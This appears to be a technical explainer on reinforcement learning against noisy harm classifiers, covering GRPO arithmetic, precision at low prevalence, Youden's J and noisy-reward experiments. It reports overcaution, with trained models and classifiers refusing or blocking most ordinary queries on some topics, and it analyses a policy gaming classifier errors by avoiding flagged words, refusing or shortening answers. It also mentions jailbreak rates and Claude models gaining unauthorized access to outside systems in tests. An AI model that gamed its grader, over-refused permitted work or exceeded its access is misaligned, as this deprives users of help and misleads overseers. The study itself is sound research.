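# What reinforcement learning learns when the harm signal is mostly classifier noise

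## What is a harm classifier, and how does reinforcement learning use one?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Training sets those probabilities, first by teaching the model to predict large amounts of existing text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so.

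Developers use this stage, among other things, to stop a model from giving harmful responses, such as working instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at a person. Even a small training run produces tens of thousands of responses, far too many for people to read, so a harm classifier scores them instead. A harm classifier is any automatic system that scores or labels a response as harmful. The model under training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A verdict of "harmful" is called a flag, and it lowers the response's reward.

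Harm classifiers flag some harmless text and miss some harmful text. While the policy still writes a lot of harmful text, most flags are correct and the mistakes matter less. If safety training works, harmful responses become rare, and most flags can then be false positives. Training still lowers the probability of whatever the classifier flags, and it is not obvious what the policy learns from then on.

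### From a flag to a change in the model

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of reinforcement learning with error-prone graders in four steps. The policy samples several responses to the same prompt, a grader gives each a reward, the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group, and it then updates the policy's parameters accordingly.

The update rests on an identity called the policy gradient. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives response y to prompt x, and r(x,y) for the reward. The direction in which to change θ so that the average reward rises is

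$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself samples. The term ∇log π is the direction that makes response y more probable, and the reward sets how hard to push that way. Subtracting a baseline, such as the typical reward for that prompt, leaves the average direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage: positive for responses that did better than usual, negative for those that did worse.

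Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind much of the recent work, takes its baseline from the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, give the advantage of response i among G responses as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

with ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. The parameters then move by

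$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where η is the learning rate.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and the classifier flags one. The flagged response gets reward 0 and the other seven get 1. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the flagged response has an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. The calculation uses only the classifier's flag, so a harmless response flagged by mistake gets the same −2.65 as a harmful one. The update pushes down every token in the flagged response, including the greeting and the punctuation, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens and the same advantage multiplies every term. A pattern emerges only over many samples, as the tokens that keep appearing in flagged responses are pushed down more often than up.

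If the classifier passes or flags all eight responses, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. So when most responses pass, the whole safety gradient comes from the few groups that contain a flag, and the accuracy of those flags matters a good deal.

Most implementations restrain changes to the policy with a KL penalty and ratio clipping. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) is a recent example of safety training that uses both. The KL penalty, weighted by β, lowers the reward more as the policy's distribution moves further from that of the reference model it started from. Ratio clipping removes any further gain from changing a token's probability once it has shifted by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time.

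### The classifiers now in use

The oldest kind of harm classifier still in use is the toxicity model, which scores how rude or abusive a passage is likely to seem, usually without using the prompt. The best-known example is the Perspective API from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service.

Guard models have largely taken over that role. These are language models fine-tuned to judge a response, together with its prompt, against a written safety policy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a new guard model of the same name, with 0.8 billion parameters, that outputs a probability of harm after every token of the response, so an application can cut the response off midway.

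A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the response and a question about it. It needs no special training. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems, includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in this role alongside dedicated guard models. Some products fall between prompted judges and guard models. For example, Jev, a commercial judge, answers a fixed yes/no question and returns only the probability of "yes".

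Rubric graders split the verdict into parts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering one dimension of the answer. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train agents, which are models that act through software tools. GPT-5.1 wrote yes/no criteria for each task, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Code checked nearly all of the criteria, and a judge model decided only whether the agent had refused. A weighted average of the results became the reward for GRPO. Explicit criteria seem to help language-model graders too. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that written scoring guidelines brought a grader's scores significantly closer to those of human annotators.

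### Turning the verdict into a reward

The simplest design bases the reward only on the classifier's verdict. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if their guard model labelled both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Loye and colleagues tried a guard reward of +1 and −1 for comparison. The two schemes are equivalent under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

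Using the classifier's probability as the reward, instead of its yes or no, lets more groups of responses contribute a gradient. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO against Jev both ways. With a reward of 0 or 1, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight equal rewards and gave no gradient. With a reward of one minus the probability of harm, that share fell to 70–75%. But the rewards in the remaining groups were much closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 early in training, against 0.41 for the binary reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a difference between a 2% and a 7% probability of harm, on two responses that any reader would call harmless, can become an advantage of ordinary size. The policy therefore keeps training on small differences in the classifier's probability even when the classifier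 flags nothing.

Neither reward measures whether the answer is useful, so most recent designs add a helpfulness term. In the same experiments, the probability reward, combined with a reward for not refusing ordinary prompts, cut the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench test from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in another. But a judge model preferred the trained model's everyday answers to the original's only 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts lowered attack success to 1.7% and 3.3% and raised the preference rates to 59% and 53%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the helpfulness term recovered only part of the loss.

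These runs come close to the situation where the harm signal is mostly classifier noise, but don't quite reach it. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool, and late in training a separate guard model still labelled 1.5% to 3.7% of the responses to those prompts unsafe.

Other methods combine the two goals differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A clear violation scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer scores low. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) assume that a filter will screen the model's output anyway. They subtract the filter's probability of harm from the helpfulness score when that probability is below one half and add it when it is above. This steers the policy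 away from borderline text and towards text that the filter can judge correctly.

### Errors and their names

A false positive is a harmless response that the classifier flags, and missed harm is a harmful response that it passes. Prevalence is the share of the policy's responses that are truly harmful, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Youden's J is the rate at which the classifier flags harmful responses minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one whose flags carry no information, and negative for one that flags harmless responses at a higher rate than harmful ones.

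HaloGuard 2.0, for example, flags about 70% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones in a test set called WildGuardTest, for a J of 0.65. On XSTest-Response, which consists of answers to safe prompts that sound dangerous and to unsafe prompts that resemble them, it flags about 94% and 5%, for a J of 0.88. J therefore depends on the text as well as the classifier, so a policy that changes its writing during training can change J. Precision also depends on prevalence. About three in four of HaloGuard's flags are correct on WildGuardTest, where 17% of the responses are harmful. That share is as high as 57% in the other five English test sets that Lenin and colleagues used.

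Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong when the model has already had safety training. Suppose a policy gives 1 harmful response in 1,000, and a classifier flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. J is 0.89, better than either HaloGuard figure, but only about one flag in twelve is correct. This policy and classifier will be the running example.

Not every classifier leans towards false positives. Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses from WildGuardTest with a probability of at least 0.93 for its verdict, and never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence. This exception is limited, though, because the test set has fewer than 1,700 responses, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 could easily go unnoticed. In the running example, even that rate would produce about as many wrong flags as right ones.

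The kind of error a classifier makes matters as much as the number of errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Among harmful responses, and likewise among harmless ones, a random error is equally likely whatever the prompt or the response says. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or response, such as a word, topic, format or length. Random error rates stay constant throughout training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to write text that triggers or avoids the errors.

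Lenin and colleagues sort their guard's false positives into three kinds, all of them systematic. Some come from the topic, as when the guard flags a defensive explanation of a software exploit. Others come from a single word, such as "shoot" in a text about photography or "coke" for the drink. The third kind comes from the prompt alone. Before they corrected the guard, its labels depended largely on the prompt and not the answer. When they gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it labelled both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. The third kind is the least dangerous for GRPO, because a guard that flags all eight answers to an alarming question gives them equal rewards, which produce no gradient. Errors over words and topics can differ between answers to the same prompt, so they can steer the policy.

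Much of the research on training with faulty graders concerns answer verifiers, programs that check whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. A verifier's "positive" is a correct answer, which raises reward, while a harm classifier's "positive" is a flag, which lowers it. An error that makes reward too high is therefore a false positive for a verifier but a false negative for a harm classifier, and the reverse is true of an error that makes reward too low.

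| What happens | Harm classifier | Answer verifier | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good response loses reward | False positive | False negative | 1% of harmless responses |
| A bad response keeps its reward | Missed harm | False positive | 10% of harmful responses |
| Share of all responses that are bad | Prevalence | Share of wrong answers | 0.1% |
| Share of penalized responses that are bad | Precision | Negative predictive value | About 8% |
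| Rate of penalizing bad responses minus rate of penalizing good ones | Youden's J | Youden's J | 0.89 |

J is the same number under both conventions, but precision differs. In a paper on verifiers, it usually means the share of accepted answers that are correct. The names of the errors also swap. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, while its systematic false positives could ruin it. For a harm classifier, those false negatives correspond to flags on harmless text, which are called false positives, and those false positives correspond to missed harm, which is called a false negative.

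### What the policy could learn

No published experiment appears to train a policy against a harm classifier while varying how rare true harm is, so most of the evidence comes from related settings. That evidence leaves several possible answers about what the policy learns, and more than one may be true in the same training run.

The training is meant to reduce harm, and correct flags still discourage harmful responses. Assuming random errors, Rad and colleagues find that the share of bad responses keeps shrinking as long as J is above zero, even if most flags are wrong.

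If the errors follow words or topics, the policy can avoid those instead. If a guard wrongly flags "shoot" in discussions of cameras, a model that stops using the word there would get more reward without being any safer. Refusing works more generally, because a refusal contains almost nothing to flag. When the Qwen Team trained a small model on the guard's verdict alone, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% with its reasoning mode switched off. Nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were appropriate. However, a version with a helpfulness reward scored nearly as well on one of the two safety measures while refusing 5.3% of the time.

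Training could also change response length. HaloGuard permanently flags a response once one token scores high enough or two in a row score moderately high. Each additional sentence is another chance to be flagged, so a policy trained with such a guard can lower that risk by writing less.

The remaining possibility is that the policy drifts aimlessly. If the flags are unrelated to the text, the updates cancel out on average, but each one still moves the parameters slightly. Over many updates, the policy can move away from where it started without becoming safer or more cautious.

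## How many flags are wrong when harm is rare?

Correct flags push the policy towards less harm, and false positives push it towards the other outcomes, so the number of each matters. If the running example has 100,000 responses and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, then 100 responses are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless responses. That makes 1,089 flags, or 1.09% of all responses. Only 90 of the flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%, so about eleven in every twelve are false positives.

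This is an application of Bayes' rule. Write p for the prevalence, t for the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and f for the share of harmless ones that it flags. The flag rate q and the precision are then

$$q = pt + (1-p)f, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{pt}{q}$$

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

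In the running example t/f is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90, which raises them from 1:999 to only about 1:11. Correct flags outnumber false ones only when the prevalence is above f/(t+f), which is about 1.1% here. Flagging every harmful response would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15%.

The next table keeps the classifier fixed and varies the prevalence.

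| Prevalence | Flag rate | Precision | Correlation between flag and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8.3% | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% | 0.09 |

A successful training run moves down this table, so the classifier's precision falls as harm becomes rarer. Suppose training cuts harm tenfold, from 1% of responses to 0.1%, and the classifier's error rates stay the same. The flag rate falls by less than half. Another tenfold cut lowers the flag rate by only 0.08 percentage points, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is then correct. A developer who watched only the flag rate would think progress had stalled.

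The policy can still gain reward at that stage, but hardly any of the gain comes from being safer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, removing every harmful response would lower the flag rate from 1.09% to 1%. Any further reduction has to come from producing less of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

### Why a high J is not enough

The classifier in the running example has a J of 0.89 at every prevalence in the table because J doesn't depend on how common harmful responses are. Training uses the responses the policy samples, nearly all of which are harmless.

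The correlation between flag and harm does take the numbers into account. Treat both as variables that are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their covariance is pt − pq, which simplifies to p(1−p)J. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho = J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

For the running example, the correlation is 0.89 × √(0.000999/0.01077), or about 0.27. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in the flags that true harm accounts for, which is only about 7%. The other 93% comes from the classifier's mistakes. At a prevalence of 10%, harm would account for 80%. When the reward is 0 for a flag and 1 otherwise, these are also the shares of the variance in reward.

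Whatever the prevalence, a harmful response still gets 0.89 less reward on average than a harmless one. But harmful responses are so rare that the policy gets few chances to learn from the difference. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and every response has the same 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 84 of the groups will contain a flag and so produce a gradient. Only about 7 of those will contain a harmful response that the classifier caught.

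Some prompts draw harmful responses far more often than others. Suppose 1% of prompts are attacks that draw a harmful response 9% of the time, and the rest draw one 0.01% of the time. Overall prevalence is still 0.1%, and overall precision is still 8.3%. But 90% of flags on the attacks are correct, compared with 0.9% on the other prompts. Overall precision stays low because the other prompts produce eleven times as many flags as the attacks. Low precision across a whole training pool can therefore hide a small group of prompts on which most flags are correct.

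### How often current models produce harm

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on plainly harmful requests in 16 areas and seven languages. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) and 99.53% of the time with the claude.ai website's system prompt. The prevalence of harmful responses was therefore 5.3% without the prompt and 0.47% with it. If the classifier from the running example judged these responses, 84% of its flags would be correct without the prompt and 30% with it, although the model's weights are the same.

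The true rate of harmful responses was probably lower than these figures. Much of the shortfall against the previous model came from questions about illegal drugs, and Anthropic says its grading was deliberately conservative. Many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail, so some readers would call those flags wrong.

These figures also cover only harmful requests, which are presumably a small part of ordinary use. If one request in a hundred were harmful and the others never led to harm, the prevalence of harm on claude.ai would be about 0.005%, and roughly one flag in 240 would be correct. One in a hundred is only an illustration, but no plausible share would make close to half of the flags on ordinary traffic correct.

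Older Claude models had lower published rates on some tests of this type. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless rate of 97.27% for Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later card, quotes 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2026 results because Anthropic keeps changing the prompts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built its current benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, because the earlier tests had become too easy, and the error rates do not represent average traffic. Published harm rates depend on the difficulty of the test as well as the safety of the model, and developers make the tests harder when harm becomes rare.

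Harmful responses are much more common when the prompts are jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. At most 8.5% and 41% of their responses were therefore harmful, since some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study of filters against requests for help with weapons, reports that the unfiltered model refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts. At rates like these, harm is common enough that nearly nine in ten flags, or more, are correct for a classifier with a 1% false positive rate.

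But jailbreaks stop producing harm once the model has learned to resist them. OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to one kind of attack, instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every successful attack counts as harmful, prevalence fell from 3.8% to 0.21%. The precision of the running example's classifier would have fallen from 78% to 16%. A developer who wants to use adversarial prompts to keep precision high needs a steady supply of new attacks that work.

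### How often classifiers flag harmless text

The best evidence on false positives comes from classifiers that companies run on real traffic. These classifiers block or reroute responses rather than supply a training reward, but they give an idea of what error rates are achievable. Their flag rates include both correct flags and false positives, so on traffic that is almost entirely harmless, the flag rate is a ceiling on the false positive rate.

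When Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), did better, flagging 0.05% of queries when it ran in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three other designs in the comparison flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%.

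The classifiers could reach such rates and still catch most attacks. One component is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. When its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of some 7,000 recorded exchanges.

A false positive rate of 0.05% is a twentieth of the rate in the running example, so harm can be about twenty times rarer before precision falls as low. This may still not be enough, because these classifiers detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is much rarer than harm in general. If 1 query in 10,000 led to a harmful exchange, at most 20% of the flags could be correct, even if the classifier caught every case. At 1 in 100,000, the limit would be 2%.

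The low rate also depends on a second check. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and their combined score cleared more than 99% of what the probe had sent. The probe could flag text too readily because a second check followed. A training run that used a similar first stage as its only source of reward would penalize all the text that stage flagged.

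Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a more extreme count. After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, some of them from reinforcement learning. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents already known and nothing else as serious. The first scan looked for signs of internet access rather than harm, so these figures don't measure a harm classifier's precision, but they show how few serious cases there can be among the flags when a scan flags about 2% of transcripts.

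General-purpose guard models have higher error rates. The next table applies three sets of error rates to the harm rates above: HaloGuard 2.0's on WildGuardTest (about 70% and 5%), the running example's, and those of a hypothetical classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05%. The results are calculations rather than measurements, because each classifier's error rates would change with the kind of text.

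| Responses | Prevalence | Precision at t = 70%, f = 5% | Precision at t = 90%, f = 1% | Precision at t = 90%, f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity jailbreaks | up to 41% | 91% | 98% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity jailbreaks | up to 8.5% | 57% | 89% | 99% |
| Fable 5.1, harmful requests, no system prompt | 5.3% | 44% | 84% | 99% |
| Fable 5.1, harmful requests, claude.ai | 0.47% | 6% | 30% | 89% |
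| Ordinary traffic, if 1 response in 10,000 is harmful | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 15% |

The prevalence below which most flags are wrong depends on the classifier. With HaloGuard's rates, it is about 7%, and a current model's responses to plainly harmful requests already fall below that. With a 0.05% false positive rate, the threshold is about 0.06%. The experiments by Lee and colleagues fall in between. If only the harmful prompts in their pool produced harm, overall prevalence late in training was 0.6% to 1.5%. At that prevalence, about 35% to 57% of the flags from the running example's classifier would be right.

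### Averages hide the topics that classifiers get wrong

A classifier can have a low false positive rate overall but a very high one on a particular topic. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds with this in mind, allowing up to 0.5% extra false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations, but up to 5% on single WildChat questions and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

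Biology is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the model could help someone develop a biological weapon and the classifier could not yet separate that from ordinary research. An August update cut the blocks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about things like symptoms and lab results. Outside testers ran into the same classifiers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions.

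A classifier that flags everything on a topic has a J of zero on that topic, since it flags harmful and harmless text equally often, but its overall J can still be high. Suppose 1% of harmless responses concern biology, and a classifier flags all of these and no other harmless text. Its overall false positive rate is 1%, the same as in the running example, and if it catches 90% of harm, its J is 0.89. But its false positives are perfectly predictable from the topic, so the policy can learn which harmless responses get flagged.

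When a classifier only blocks responses, a wide safety margin can be reasonable. A wrongly blocked biology question went to a less capable model, which Anthropic judged acceptable given how much damage a missed weapons request could do. In training, the same false positive would change the model, and the change would remain after someone had fixed the classifier.

### Disagreement over what counts as harm

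All these calculations assume that each response is either harmful or not, but for many responses that depends on who is judging and by what rules. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI rewrote its rules on illegal activity. Under the old rules, the model had to refuse any prompt that came too close to asking for instructions. The new test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. A classifier trained on the old rules would produce false positives under the new ones, because it would flag some responses that now count as good answers.

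Automatic graders also have to classify unclear cases one way or the other. Yuan and colleagues give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of an ambiguous request, since it could come from an attacker or a computer security student. Their intent classifier tended to label such requests malicious.

Disagreements like this matter more as harm becomes rarer. In the running example, suppose reviewers agree that 1 response in 1,000 is harmful and disagree about another 1 in 1,000, and the classifier flags 90% of both. Precision is 15% if the disputed responses count as harmful and a little under 8% if they do not. Measuring a low false positive rate therefore requires very accurate human labels. If annotators wrongly mark 1 harmless response in 200 as harmful, a classifier that agrees with all their labels will appear to have no false positives, even though its real rate is 0.5%.

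Estimates of prevalence are just as fragile. Solving the flag-rate formula for p gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{J}$$

In the running example, where the flag rate is 1.09%, using the correct false positive rate of 1% gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. A developer who believed the false positive rate was 0.9% would estimate a prevalence of 0.21%, about twice the true value, and one who believed it was 1.1% would estimate a prevalence below zero.

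## What does the policy learn if the classifier's errors are random?

If the classifier's errors are random, the policy doesn't learn mostly from them, even though there are eleven wrong flags for every correct one. Every harmless response in the running example has the same 1% chance of being flagged, so the policy can get fewer flags only by producing less harm, not by avoiding a word, refusing or writing less.

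### The true signal survives, multiplied by J

Angluin and Laird proved a version of this result for ordinary classification in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Their learner infers a rule from labelled examples, and each label is flipped at random with probability e. Learning still works for any e below one half if the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. But their bound on the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1−2e)², so it is 25 times as large at a flip rate of 40% as at a rate close to zero.

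In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) allowed the two classes to have different error rates, an assumption called class-conditional noise. A harm classifier with random errors fits this assumption exactly, with one error rate for harmful responses and another for harmless ones. They showed that a learner who knows both rates can turn the loss on noisy labels into an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean ones. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They described the noise with a table of the probability of each observed reward given each true reward. When there are two possible rewards, the determinant of that table is J, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

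The reason J appears takes only a few lines to show. Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, and let r̃ be the reward from the classifier, 1 unless it flags the response. As before, t is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags and f the share of harmless ones. The average classifier reward is 1−f for a harmless response and 1−t for a harmful one. A single formula covers both:

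$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*] = (1-t) + J\,r^*$$

In the running example a harmless response earns 0.99 on average and a harmful one 0.1. The constant 1−t goes to every response alike, so it has no effect on the average gradient, just as subtracting a baseline has none. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = J\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]$$

The average update therefore points in the same direction as it would with a perfect classifier, and is 89% as long when J is 0.89. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove this for a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which false positives increase, so the factor becomes J times the ratio of the true standard deviation to the observed one. In the running example, this factor is 0.27 for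 very large groups, which is also the correlation between flag and harm.

### A group of eight

Real groups are small, and the arithmetic is different for them. In the running example, 8.4% of groups of eight contain a flag, and about 96% of those contain exactly one. The flagged response then has the familiar advantage of −2.65, whether the flag is right or wrong. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G−1 in place of G gives −2.47.)

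Random false positives nearly cancel out because a harmless response gets a small positive advantage when another response in its group is flagged. The classifier flags a harmless response 1% of the time, and its advantage then averages about −2.58. It would be −2.65 if the flagged response were always the only one in its group. The other 99% of the time, its advantage is usually zero but rises to +0.38 when another response is flagged, which gives an average of +0.028. Weighted by frequency, the two cases contribute −0.026 and +0.028, so the average advantage of a harmless response is about +0.002. For a harmful response, it is −2.32.

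The gap between those averages is 88% of what a perfect classifier would produce, compared with 27% in very large groups. In a very large group, a perfect classifier would give a 1-in-1,000 harmful response an advantage of about −32, because almost all the other responses get the same reward. False positives raise the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks a flagged response's advantage to −9.5. In a group of eight, no advantage can go below −2.65 even without false positives, so they shrink it much less.

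In small groups, false positives make the update less steady. Suppose each flagged response moves the parameters by one unit, in the same direction for all harmful responses and in unrelated directions for harmless ones. A round of 1,000 groups contains about 7 correct flags and 80 false ones. The correct flags add up to 7 units of movement away from harm. The false ones mostly cancel, leaving about √80, or 9 units, in a random direction, so the noise in one round is slightly larger than the signal. But the signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the noise in proportion to the square root of that number. After 100 rounds, the signal is about 720 units and the noise only 89.

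If harm is ten times rarer, at a prevalence of 0.01%, a round averages 0.7 correct flags but still has about 80 false ones. The signal then needs around 150 rounds to match the noise, compared with fewer than two before, which is a hundredfold increase in training. With a perfect classifier, the increase would be only tenfold, because there would be no false flags to average out. Real harmful responses don't all push the policy in the same direction, so actual training would probably take longer.

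### How the share of harmful responses falls over time

Rad and colleagues derive an equation for the whole course of training from the average update. They start with a policy that can give only two responses to a prompt, a bad one with probability p and a good one with probability 1−p. The policy has a single parameter, the logit z, with p = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

Raising z makes the bad response more probable. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1−p for the bad response and −p for the good one. If the average advantages of the two are A_bad and A_good, the average update to z is

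$$p\,(1-p)\,A_{\text{bad}} - (1-p)\,p\,A_{\text{good}} = -\,p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{good}}-A_{\text{bad}})$$

Under random errors the gap A_good − A_bad equals J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again. With learning rate η, the share of bad responses then follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

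where t in the derivative is training time and q is the flag rate.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the bad share falls towards zero if J is positive and grows towards one if J is negative. If J is exactly zero, the average push disappears and only random movement remains. A KL penalty changes the end point, but Rad and colleagues leave it out at this stage.

Because of the factor p², progress slows sharply when bad responses are rare. One p appears because the policy must sample a bad response before training can penalize it, and the other because a shift in the logit hardly changes a probability that is already close to zero. Even with a perfect classifier, the equation gives a rate about 4,000 times slower at a prevalence of 0.1% than at 50%, where learning is fastest.

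Rad and colleagues also divide the good responses into several types. When J is above zero, the most common good type gradually replaces the others, even though the classifier treats them all alike, because the policy samples it most often, so training reinforces it most. This also happens with a perfect classifier. So if refusing is already the most common harmless answer to a prompt, the equation predicts that refusals will become more common for that prompt, even if no classifier errors favour them.

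When p is close to zero, how fast the bad share falls depends on whether the classifier ever flags harmless responses. If it does, the rewards keep varying even after harm has almost gone, and σ settles at √(f(1−f)). The equation then has the bad share falling like 1/t. If the classifier never flags harmless responses, σ shrinks along with p, which makes each remaining push larger, and the bad share falls like 1/t². Ten times as much training therefore cuts harm tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

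Missing harmful responses does not have this effect. A classifier that catches only half of them but never flags a harmless one still gives the faster decline, although late in training it leaves about twice the share of bad responses that a perfect classifier would at the same point. When harm is rare, the false positive rate therefore matters beyond its effect on J. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time, but this holds only while σ stays about the same, which requires plenty of bad responses.

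The late-time result also assumes very large groups, because it uses the average reward and standard deviation over all possible responses. The next table gives the solution to the equation for both cases, with time in units of one over the learning rate. Only the ratios are meaningful for a real model.

| Fall in prevalence | Very large groups, perfect classifier | Very large groups, running example | Groups of eight, perfect classifier | Groups of eight, running example |
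|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 43 | 112 | 343 | 391 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 137 | 1,020 | 3,400 | 3,880 |

In very large groups, false positives make the second tenfold cut in harm take more than seven times as long. In groups of eight they add only 14%, but the cut takes much longer with or without them. Because the advantage there cannot go below −2.65, harm falls only like 1/t instead of 1/t², even with a perfect classifier. These figures are averages over many runs, so they leave out the random movement that false positives add to each run.

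### Experiments with random flips

Several groups have tested the theory by training models on math or programming problems, where a program can check the answers, and deliberately corrupting the rewards. In these experiments, a wrong answer stands for a harmful response, and a correct answer that loses its reward stands for a false positive.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They chose independently for each answer whether to flip its reward, trained for 1,410 steps, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

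| J | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rewarded | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

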